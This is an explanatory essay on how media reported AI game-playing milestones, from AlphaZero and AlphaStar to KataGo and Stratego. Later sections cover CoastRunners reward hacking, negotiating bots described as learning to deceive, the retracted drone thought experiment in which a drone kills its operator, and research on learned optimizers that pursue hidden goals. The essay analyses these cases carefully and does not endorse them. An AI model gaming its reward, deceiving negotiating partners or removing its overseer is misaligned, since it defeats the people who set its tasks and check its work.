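Several reports got AlphaZero's training times wrong. Doggers wrote in *AlphaZero Chess*, an otherwise valuable collection of grandmasters' reactions, that AlphaZero won the match "after just four hours of self-training", but the full training took nine. Crowder (2018) wrote in *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AlphaZero played 44 million practice games in four hours. That is the total for all nine hours, and the count at four hours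 was about 19 million, going by the share of training completed. Klein wrote in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that after the match AlphaZero "trained" for two hours and then beat Elmo, the best shogi program. That makes it sound as if the same player moved on to a new game, but the shogi player was a separate network that had trained for twelve hours.

Even the correct number tells a reader little without the hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the games and 64 second-generation ones to train the network. To convert the hours on the clock into processor-hours, multiply by the number of processors:

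$$5{,}064 \times 4 = 20{,}256 \text{ processor-hours, or about 2.3 years on one chip}$$

$$5{,}064 \times 9 = 45{,}576 \text{ processor-hours, or about 5.2 years on one chip}$$

This total is rough because it adds two kinds of chip together. The *Science* paper gives 16 second-generation chips instead of 64, which hardly changes the total. According to that paper, a first-generation TPU runs a trained network about as fast as a Titan V, an expensive graphics card of the time. The four hours are therefore roughly equivalent to one such card running nonstop for over two years. A person who played twenty games a day would need more than 2,500 years to play 19 million.

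Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Doggers that "4 hours of learning" was "highly misleading" given the massive hardware used. His criticism is right about the headlines but a little harsh on the preprint, which gives the processor count in the paragraph before the four-hour figure. DeepMind (2018) repeated the figure in its public post on the *Science* paper, saying that AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish "after just 4 hours", and described the scale of training only as "millions of games".

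### The argument over Stockfish

AlphaZero won 28 games of the 2017 match, drew 72 and lost none. Chess players and programmers objected to the conditions almost at once, and Romstad's list was the most technical. Stockfish has code that identifies critical positions and gives them extra time, and a fixed minute per move made that code useless. The version was a year old. It ran on 64 threads (parallel streams of computation), far more than anyone had properly tested, and its hash table, the memory where a chess program stores positions it has already examined, was too small for that many threads. The preprint gives the table's size as one gigabyte, though ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* later put it at 32 megabytes.

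The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who called the match "dishonest", was more concerned that Stockfish played without an opening book. Stockfish plays best with this store of prepared first moves. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival program Komodo, added that AlphaZero had in effect built its own book during training.

Nakamura also complained that AlphaZero was "basically using the Google super computer" against something like a laptop. He made Smithsonian's mistake in reverse, because the 5,000 chips were used for training, while AlphaZero played the match on a single machine with four TPUs. Stockfish had 64 threads, a good deal more than a laptop. The two setups are hard to compare because Stockfish can't use a TPU.

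Among the critics, Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions, and Nakamura expected the same winner by a smaller margin. The *Science* paper reports a longer match under conditions closer to those of a computer chess championship.

| | Preprint, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
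| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |

Both predictions came true. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead fell from about 100 Elo points to about 50. Several conditions changed at once, so nobody can say which mattered most. But AlphaZero still won, and it also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

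The 2017 headlines got the winner right but exaggerated the margin. "Destroys" overstated the result of a match with 72 draws, and it would have been even less accurate for the 2018 rematch. Scientific American reported that result correctly: 155 wins in 1,000 games, six losses and the rest drawn.

### MuZero and the rules

In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which is usually described as having mastered chess, shogi, Go and Atari games without being told the rules. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out what position each imagined move would lead to, while MuZero's search uses a learned model. A network turns the board or screen into an internal state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, and predicts how that state changes after each move, along with the likely result. The researchers write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning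 most accurate.

This makes the summary mostly fair, and fairer than "four hours to learn the rules" was for AlphaZero. But the summary leaves out that a program outside the network still ran the real game, supplying the legal moves at each actual turn and the final result. MuZero could learn the consequences of moves only because that program applied the rules correctly millions of times.

Marcus had predicted that one system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing system. MuZero handled both by learning something that people had previously supplied, but it added a new component to do the learning and kept the tree search, which Marcus had thought was the most important part.

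### "Self-learning" in 2026

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, now runs a London company called Ineffable Intelligence. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, which the Chinese finance site CFi called a European record for a first funding round. Coverage of the company has kept the old vocabulary. In June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a computing deal "to pursue a self-learning AI". *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) described the company as an "anti-LLM" developer of "superlearners". (LLMs, or large language models, learn from human text.) In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing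 programs.

These reporters rightly used "wants to", "pursue" and "bet", which describe an aim. The news was a funding round, a computing contract and six hires, none of which is evidence that the aim is achievable. The hires do have relevant records. According to CFi, four came from DeepMind, where the group's work included AlphaStar and a weather-forecasting model.

The table of inputs suggests that AlphaGo Zero depended heavily on the rules of Go. It could play 4.9 million games in three days because the rules fit in a short program, and it could learn from those games because the rules always determine a winner. MuZero could search without being given the rules, but it still needed a game to play and a score at the end. What could replace the game and the final score is an open question for a company that hopes to go far beyond games. Readers who remember AlphaGo Zero as a machine that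 learned from nothing, an idea that resurfaced in coverage of the reasoning model R1, may think this problem is already solved.

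## Did game-playing agents beat people on equal terms?

Game-playing agents mostly didn't beat people on equal terms, though the terms didn't always favor the machine. Even AlphaZero's first match with Stockfish, between two programs, set off a long argument about time limits and memory. A match between a person and a program has many more terms to settle, such as how much of the game each player sees and how fast each may act. Headlines usually left out these terms, which researchers had usually published.

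### Atari and the games tester

In 2015 DeepMind published its extended Atari agent in *Nature* as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The human in "human-level" was a professional games tester. Mnih and colleagues gave the tester about two hours of practice on each of 49 games, then averaged the scores from about 20 attempts of up to five minutes each. They rated the agent on a scale where random play counts as 0% and the tester as 100%:

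$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{tester} - \text{random}}$$

They counted 75% or more as human-level, and the agent managed that on 29 of the 49 games.

In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and the agent 401.2. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, the agent got 1,327%. People have reached the game's maximum score of 864, so the percentage is that high mostly because the tester had only two hours to learn, while the agent had practiced for about 38 days of game time. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past several traps before scoring anything, the agent got 0%.

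The researchers took steps to make the comparison fair. They turned off the sound for the tester because the agent had none, and they let the agent choose a new action only on every fourth frame. Their main point was that one method could learn dozens of games from the screen, and that doesn't depend on who the tester was. But the claim that the agent was as good as people at Atari games would have been true only for 29 games and one tester.

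### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Professionals play Dota 2 in teams of five. In 2017 an early OpenAI program beat a well-known professional, Danil Ishutin, in one-on-one games, which test only part of the skill that team matches require. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company, announced a victory over the "world's best players in competitive eSports". In August 2018 the five-player version, OpenAI Five, lost both its games against professional teams at the sport's annual championship.

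Eight months later OpenAI published *OpenAI Five Defeats Dota 2 World Champions*. OpenAI Five had beaten OG, the reigning champions, two games to none, but at a reduced version of the game. The teams picked their heroes from a pool of 17, while the full game had 117. A team can choose five heroes from 17 in 6,188 ways, and from 117 in about 168 million, so OG could not use much of what they knew about combining heroes. Both sides also played without the items that let one player control several units at once.

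*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's paper from later in 2019, documents these limits and some help the program received. OpenAI Five read the state of the game directly from the software as a list of numbers, not from a screen, and hand-written rules chose which items it bought. OpenAI did slow the program's reactions to about a fifth of a second, roughly a person's speed. Training took ten months and about 45,000 years of simulated play.

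Two games are a small sample, and OpenAI's next test is better evidence. OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days under the same restrictions. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, so it was far stronger than almost everyone who tried. Still, 29 teams beat it at least once, even with the game limited to 17 heroes.

StarCraft II caused the best-known dispute over fairness. Players build an economy and an army at the same time, and a good professional performs several actions a second. In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, winning all five games against each. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either man. But during fights its rate jumped far above what any person can do accurately, and useless clicks inflate professionals' averages.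 AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. Komincz then won a live game against a newer version that had to move the camera. Ars Technica told readers in its headline that the fight hadn't been fair.

DeepMind changed the terms for the version of AlphaStar described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that October. Vinyals and colleagues gave it a camera view and capped it at 22 actions in any five seconds. It then played anonymously on the public server, where it reached the top league with each of the game's three races (the factions a player can choose) and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. Human play contributed a lot to this result. Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by strong players, and that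 stage alone put it above 84% of people on the server.

In September 2026 Kahn described AlphaStar in Fortune as a system "that could beat the world's best human players". The *Nature* result doesn't support this. If 100,000 people hold a rank, a program above 99.8% of them still has up to 200 people ahead of it, including the world's best. AlphaStar did beat a leading professional 5–0, but in earlier matches, under terms DeepMind later tightened. Kahn's description in effect combines that result with the fairer conditions of the *Nature* evaluation. Passing descriptions like this one, in a story about hiring, tend to leave out the conditions of old results.

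### A dogfight in a simulator

In August 2020 a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated air combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organized the contest, called the AlphaDogfight Trials. Breaking Defense, a trade outlet, wrote that AI had slain a top F-16 pilot, but its headline included the crucial qualifier "simulation."

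The simulator gave the program the exact position and speed of both aircraft at every moment. A real aircraft has to estimate these with sensors, which an opponent will try to fool. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't feel the turns. They fought only with guns, at close range, though modern air combat usually begins with missiles from far away. Heron's program also won many exchanges by flying straight at its opponent and firing. Air Force training rules forbid this because the aircraft might collide, but a simulated collision does no real damage.

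The trials showed that a program with perfect information could aim and maneuver better than a very good pilot in a setting that rewarded those skills. DARPA treated the result as a starting point. In 2023 its researchers flew a real jet under AI control against a piloted F-16, but when they announced the tests the following year, they didn't reveal who had won.

### Beating the unbeatable program

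KataGo is a free Go program that learned mainly through self-play, using an improved version of AlphaZero's method. Its main developer, David Wu, released it in 2019. It is far stronger than any human player under ordinary conditions, but in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against it without a handicap.

Pelrine learned his method from another program. Researchers at FAR AI, a California organization, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. In normal self-play, both sides improve together, so training corrects many of the weaknesses they exploit in each other. An attacker facing an opponent that doesn't change can keep searching until it finds a weakness that self-play never exposed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reported that the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman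 settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker.

PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* explained that the attacking program played over a million games against KataGo and found a plan that a person could carry out. Pelrine slowly built a big ring of stones around one of KataGo's groups while playing elsewhere to distract it. A decent club player would have seen the danger, but KataGo often didn't until it was too late. The article also noted that Pelrine "had a bit of help".

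The English edition of Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, reversed the result in its headline. *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* also calls it the first such incident in the seven years since Lee Sedol, which makes sense only if the human won. The body of the article describes Pelrine's victory correctly, so a machine translation probably swapped winner and loser. The article also quotes Pelrine's view that an intermediate amateur could learn the tactic.

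Despite these defeats, KataGo would still easily beat Pelrine in ordinary games. "Superhuman" accurately described how it does against opponents who play good Go, but reporters and researchers alike had let the word mean that no human could win. KataGo's developers have since trained it on the positions it misjudged. The Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz (Lantz, in *Go Lives*), considers the obvious versions of the attack more or less fixed but expects that many other weaknesses exist. A 2024 follow-up study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, supports that expectation. It tested several defenses, and newly trained attackers got past all of them.

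### Shin Jin-seo's two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. The organizers never presented it as an even contest. The headline of a July 1 preview by 이 (2026), *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, mentioned Shin's two extra stones before the prize money and the car.

| | Shin | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
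| Start | Two stones on the board before KataGo's first move | Half a point of compensation, instead of about seven |
| Time | Five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move | 20 seconds a move |
| Thinking during the opponent's turn | Yes | No |

Black moves first in Go, so in an even game White gets extra points, called komi, to make up for it. Shin played Black with an extra stone, and White got almost no komi. Morse values the whole head start at about 18 points.

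Lantz calls the two-stone handicap "only a slight advantage", about one extra move. Between two professionals it would be enormous, but Morse describes casual online games in which professionals take the same two stones against FineArt, another leading program, and lose around 90% of the time. Those games allow only a minute a move, so Shin's five hours also helped him. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), most people in the Go world expected the human to lose and would have counted a single win as a success.

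The same report gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the last game, which is hard to reconcile with those expectations. Such figures normally come from a Go program and estimate each side's chance of winning if both play as well as the program from that point, so they don't account for one side being human.

Shin lost the first game by resignation. The second lasted almost five hours, and he won it by 4.5 points, then took the third by 11.5. Since he began the third game about 18.5 points ahead, he gave up roughly

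$$18.5 - 11.5 = 7 \text{ points}$$

over the whole game. In an even game with normal komi, the same quality of play would have lost by around seven points. Morse finds even this astonishing, but warns against reading it as a forecast, because a player who is ahead plays differently. Shin gave away some points on purpose to keep the position simple.

The limits on KataGo also mattered. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reported that KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin thought. Morse believes the organizers also left KataGo's handicap mode switched off. KataGo's developers trained this mode by having a copy that ran many simulations play one that ran few, so that the stronger copy learned which complications a weaker player can't handle. Without it, the program plays as if its opponent were its equal, which is poor strategy for a player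 who starts 18 points behind.

The second game shows a related weakness. KataGo entered one of the longest and most complicated known corner sequences, where an opponent working out the moves during the game would probably make a mistake. Shin had memorized the sequence, partly by studying KataGo. KataGo's training games had never included an opponent who could play such a sequence from memory. Morse thinks the tactic from 2023 played no part in either win.

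Beating KataGo from two stones was therefore a real achievement, but readers first need to know about the handicap to understand it. 观察者网 led with the handicap ("Given two stones, world number one beats AI") and stated in the article that the match was not on equal terms. After the second game, 천 (2026) put the two stones in the headline, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. The article's summary called Shin the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, even if with a handicap, which is about as strong a claim as the record supports.

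Other reports left the two-stone handicap out of their headlines. After the same game, 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) announced that Shin was the first person in history to break through the KataGo wall, and mentioned the handicap only in its summary. 羊城晚报 explained it well in the article. When Shin won the match, 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, and 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, both punned on his surname, which sounds like the Korean word for "god", by writing of a divine move that had surpassed AI. Neither article mentions in its headline or summary that he had started ahead.

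Leaving out the handicap could also make KataGo look weaker than it was. 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, presented Shin's loss in the first game as another human failure to get past AI, ten years after Lee Sedol. The headline and summary again left out the handicap stones, so a reader would learn that KataGo had beaten the best player in the world, but not that it had given him an 18-point start.

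In September, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly reported that Shin "became the first human to defeat the AI platform KataGo on July 21". Shin had already beaten KataGo on July 19. Pelrine had beaten it without a handicap in 2023, and PC Gamer had covered that win too.

The headline and opening of the September article don't mention the two stones, though the article probably does further down. In an online discussion, a commenter called CobraCommander quoted a news story, apparently this one, that called a two-stone handicap "seemingly standard for matches between humans and top AIs". That is roughly right, since FineArt gives professionals the same start. Another commenter replied that the headline had made them think the games had no handicap until they read the article. This is only one reader, but many people never read past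 the headline and would not learn about the handicap.

Humans had lost most of these handicap matches before 2026, but not all of them, as CobraCommander concluded. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020) reports that Lee Sedol took two stones against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019, won the opening game, then lost the next two games and the match. The new achievement in 2026 was winning a whole match, with serious preparation and prize money, against a program as strong as KataGo.

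### Stratego and the word "first"

Ataraxos played Stratego on unequal terms that favored the human. Stratego is a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces and can't identify an opponent's piece until it fights one of their own. According to DeepMind (2022), the game is hard for a program because players can bluff and because a game often runs to hundreds of moves, which makes it difficult to tell which moves mattered.

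DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 games on an online site that year. Gizmodo's *DeepMind’s New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in ‘Stratego’* reported this as an 84% win rate against top human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that DeepNash "did not reach the level of top humans". Both descriptions can be honest, because a good record against strong players on one website doesn't prove that DeepNash could beat the world's best in a long match.

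Sokota and colleagues arranged such a match between Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, on terms that helped him look for weaknesses. The 20 games took place over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so any trick he discovered would keep working. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this arrangement a large handicap for the machine. Niemeijer's clock was fairly quick, at 15 minutes a game and three free seconds a move, but that was the site's standard setting, and Ataraxos used only about 1.26 seconds a move.

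Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. If each decisive game had been a coin toss, the chance of winning at least 15 out of 16 would have been

$$\frac{16+1}{2^{16}} = \frac{17}{65{,}536} \approx 0.00026$$

The researchers warn that the games behind this figure weren't independent, since Niemeijer kept changing his approach. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against the program and won two. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* lets anyone replay the whole match with the champion. This seems the fairest test among the contests with people described here, though the program had played 163 million practice games.

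The news came out on September 30, 2026, when *Nature* published the paper. MIT's press release, Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reported the main result correctly but added that the system "outperformed top human players in other strategic games". The paper reports this for only one other game, Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side. In the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu, the researchers compared their programs with other programs. They also trained a separate program for each game, so no single system did all of this. Zewe mentions military maneuvers and business negotiations as possible uses. According to the paper, practical use requires a fast, accurate simulator of the problem, but there is no ready-made simulator for a negotiation.

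The next day Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026) wrongly reported that AI had beaten a human at Stratego for the first time and that people had won every earlier match. DeepNash had already won 42 matches against people. Sokota and colleagues had correctly claimed the first *superhuman* result in the game's history, and the article made the claim false by leaving out "superhuman". PC Gamer made much the same mistake with Shin, whose win was a first only under particular conditions.

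Российская газета also opened its report by writing that AI keeps demonstrating its intention to surpass its human creator in everything. The match record can establish how well Ataraxos plays, but it isn't evidence about whether the program intends anything.

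## Do game-playing agents want to win?

Российская газета was not alone in crediting a program with intentions. Reporters write that agents want points, crave rewards or decide to cheat, and researchers use similar language. Often this is only shorthand for what a program does, but it also implies a prediction: a program that wants points would pursue them in situations it wasn't trained for and object when people got in the way. Two of the best-known scare stories about AI relied on that prediction. One grew out of a real experiment with a harmless outcome, and the other described an experiment that never took place.

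### Facebook's negotiating bots

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs at Facebook's AI laboratory to negotiate how to split a set of books, hats and balls. Each player was given its own point values for the items but not the other player's. The items were worth 10 points in total to each player. A player scored the value of its share, but both scored zero if they didn't agree on a split.

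The researchers began with supervised learning on 5,808 negotiations between people. The resulting program wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it practice against another program and adjusted it with the policy-gradient rule, using the points it scored as the reward.

When the researchers adjusted both programs at once, the wording drifted away from English. The reward depended only on the final split, so if one program produced an odd phrase and the other happened to respond with a good offer, training made the phrase more likely. No person took part who might have failed to understand it. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* drew on a sample of the bots' dialogue that Facebook had given the magazine Fast Co. Design, in which one line began "i can i i".

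Lewis and colleagues made two changes. They kept the practice partner fixed as an imitator of human negotiators, so the learner had to write things that such a partner could handle. They also made one supervised update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates, which pulled the wording back toward English. This worked well enough that when the finished programs negotiated with people online, few seemed to realize they were dealing with machines.

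The first reports were calm. *Facebook AI chatbots made up their own language by accident* (2017), on the Philippine site Inquirer Technology, introduced the work on June 20 as research on negotiation. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported that the researchers "needed to tweak their model" because of the drift. Both headlines used the word "language", which went further than Lewis and colleagues, who wrote only of "divergence from human language", but readers got the right general idea.

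Six weeks later, the press was presenting the same experiment as an emergency. TheBlaze's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017) said the bots' language seemed incomprehensible to the developers but clear to the bots. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected viral headlines, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported that The Sun asked whether machines were taking over and that the Australian channel Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

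The Register published its rebuttal on August 1, a day after the excitement peaked. On the same day Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, noted that a Facebook blog post had already explained that the wording might drift. The Independent, the source of TheBlaze's story, mentioned that the researchers had not panicked but kept the words "shut down", which have some basis because Facebook did abandon the version that drifted. *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI*, from the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, more accurately reports that the researchers reprogrammed the bots. The June paper had described this fix before the headlines appeared. Four years later another fact-checker, Misbar, still thought the story worth debunking, in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021).

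The Independent also repeated a claim that deserved more scrutiny. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" simply by trying to achieve their goals. In their example, only the hats were worth points to one program. It first asked for everything except the ball, then "conceded" the books, took both hats and scored the full 10 points.

"Trying" is a fair word for this program. Before each message it drafted ten candidates, simulated five endings to the conversation for each, and sent the one with the best expected score. "Deceive" has less support. The researchers say deceit requires a guess about what the other side believes, and they didn't test whether the program made one. A negotiator can do well by opening with a large demand and then retreating, without guessing what the other side believes.

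The hard bargaining also had a drawback that the scare stories left out. The most aggressive version outscored its human partners by 4.6 points to 4.2 on average, but the two sides reached a deal only 57% of the time because people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The version that only imitated people reached a deal 77% of the time and scored slightly higher, averaging 4.7 points.

### The drone test that never happened

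In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that scored points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval to strike. In his account, as reported by PolitiFact, the drone killed the operator when the operator refused, and after further training not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

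Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the society's published summary of the talk, which introduced the drone story as "one simulated test". So the reporters who picked it up on Thursday, June 1 were following a respectable source. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* presented it as a real test. The original headline of PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, which survives in the article's web address, also gave the drone a motive, claiming it had killed the operator "because the operator wouldn't let it kill everything it wanted to".

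The correction took about a day. The Air Force denied on Thursday evening that it had run the test. On Friday the society added a note to its summary in which Hamilton admitted misspeaking and explained that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Jalopnik, The War Zone and PC Gamer all updated their stories. South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* put the retraction in its headline, and *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, traced a widely shared screenshot to the society's summary.

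Hamilton kept defending the story as an illustration of the real challenges of military AI, and it continued to circulate as one. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's entry, *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*, includes both the denial and Hamilton's defense. Its title adds an error, since generative AI makes text or images and Hamilton's drone did neither. It is reasonable to cite a thought experiment in a debate on autonomous weapons, as long as nobody presents it as a test result.

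Under plain trial-and-error training, the drone could have learned to kill its operator only if the simulator included the operator as something the drone could hit and let the drone strike without approval once the operator was dead. The drone would also have had to kill the operator by chance at least once and then score more points, because training can only strengthen what an agent has already done. These conditions are demanding, though designers do leave gaps in simulators. A program that planned ahead could find the move without having tried it. Hamilton's version, in which the drone works out that the operator is in its way, fits only that kind of program.

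### The boat that went in circles

Reward hacking had already happened with a real agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people assume the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also race well.

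The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

OpenAI's post contained most of what anyone retelling the story needed: the reward, the designers' assumption, the behavior and the comparison with people. It called the behavior "harmless and amusing" in a video game but argued that the same mistake could be dangerous elsewhere. Its most loaded wording is the claim that a bad reward can lead an agent to put "the acquisition of reward signals" above other measures of success. This makes it sound as if the agent had considered finishing the race and chosen the points instead, when its training had never rewarded finishing.

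Later accounts have kept the main facts but made small errors. DeepMind (2020) said the designers had given the agent a "shaping reward" for hitting green blocks, meaning an extra reward for steps toward a goal. In OpenAI's account, the agent's only reward was the game's own score, so the points for hitting blocks were already part of the game. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, files the case under "post-deployment", although it happened while OpenAI was training agents for research.

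### Can a reward become a goal?

OpenAI's post does not show whether the boat wanted points or only the targets that earned them. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For the boat, the targets and the points always came together. To apply this test, OpenAI would have had to build a course where the targets no longer raised the score and watch whether the boat still went after them, but the post describes no such experiment.

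Turner's main argument is that training strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded action. If a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can, each press strengthens whatever made it notice the trash and reach for it. The robot has never done anything for the sake of the button, so training has had no such motive to strengthen. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it.

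Turner argues that selecting agents for getting reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that seek reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and most people don't organize their lives around that. Selecting for reward selects equally hard for everything that goes along with reward. If agents earn reward only by reaching the one red object in a room, training favors agents that head for red objects as much as agents that head for reward.

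Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made the same comparison with evolution three years earlier, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), as part of a larger argument that distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

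Training might produce such a system, they argue, and its objective could differ from the reward. Imagine an agent that learns to walk through mazes in which every door is red. Two objectives then fit its training equally well:

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reaches a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reaches something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

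In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent might go straight to a chair, much as the agent in the coin experiment kept heading right. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system that understands the reward well enough to score highly while pursuing some other goal. They also concede that very little is known about when training produces an optimizer.

Neither Turner nor Hubinger and colleagues support the idea, implied by most reports, that an agent automatically comes to want its reward. Turner thinks agents will instead mostly come to value things that accompanied reward in training, such as clean floors, while Hubinger and colleagues leave more possibilities open.

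The 2019 definition also gives a partial answer about games. A program that plays with tree search is an optimizer because its designers built it as one. During the match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo searched for moves with the best estimated chance of winning, so "AlphaGo was trying to win" is about as accurate as a plain-English description can be. Its training counted a win by half a point the same as a rout, so knowing that it was trying to win, not to win by a lot, helps readers understand why it had no reason to run up the score. The boat's designers built no search into it. It may have been a set of learned habits, or something more goal-like may have formed inside the network, and its behavior alone can't show which.

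Turner's argument has two weak points. According to one reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, an online discussion, it can fail even for policy-gradient training because of meta-learning, in which a network trained on many tasks learns how to learn. Such a network might use the rewards it sees within a task to work out which actions are rewarded, and then seek more reward. The other weak point is pretraining, whose effects Turner said in 2022 were still unanalyzed. A game-playing network starts with random numbers and has no concept of a reward. A language model has read about reinforcement learning, and about people who game their performance reviews, before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it writes or represents something like "the test probably checks for this", and a high score follows, training can strengthen that kind of thought, which Turner's trash robot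 lacked.

### What researchers have found inside language models

Since 2025 researchers have looked for reward-related concepts in language models, and the results are easy to overinterpret. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) found that under 1% of the units in a layer, which it calls "value neurons", were enough to predict whether a model would go on to answer correctly. Other units, which it calls "dopamine neurons", track how much the chance of a correct answer has just gone up or down. Switching off the top 1% of value neurons in one model, one layer at a time, reduced its accuracy on a mathematics test from 75% to an average of 20%, while switching off random units had almost no effect.

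A headline about AI with dopamine would be easy to write, but Xu and colleagues chose the names by analogy with neuroscience and call their causal evidence preliminary. They found a forecast of success, something TD-Gammon also computed. Such a forecast doesn't require wanting to win, just as a bookmaker can quote accurate odds on a match without caring who wins.

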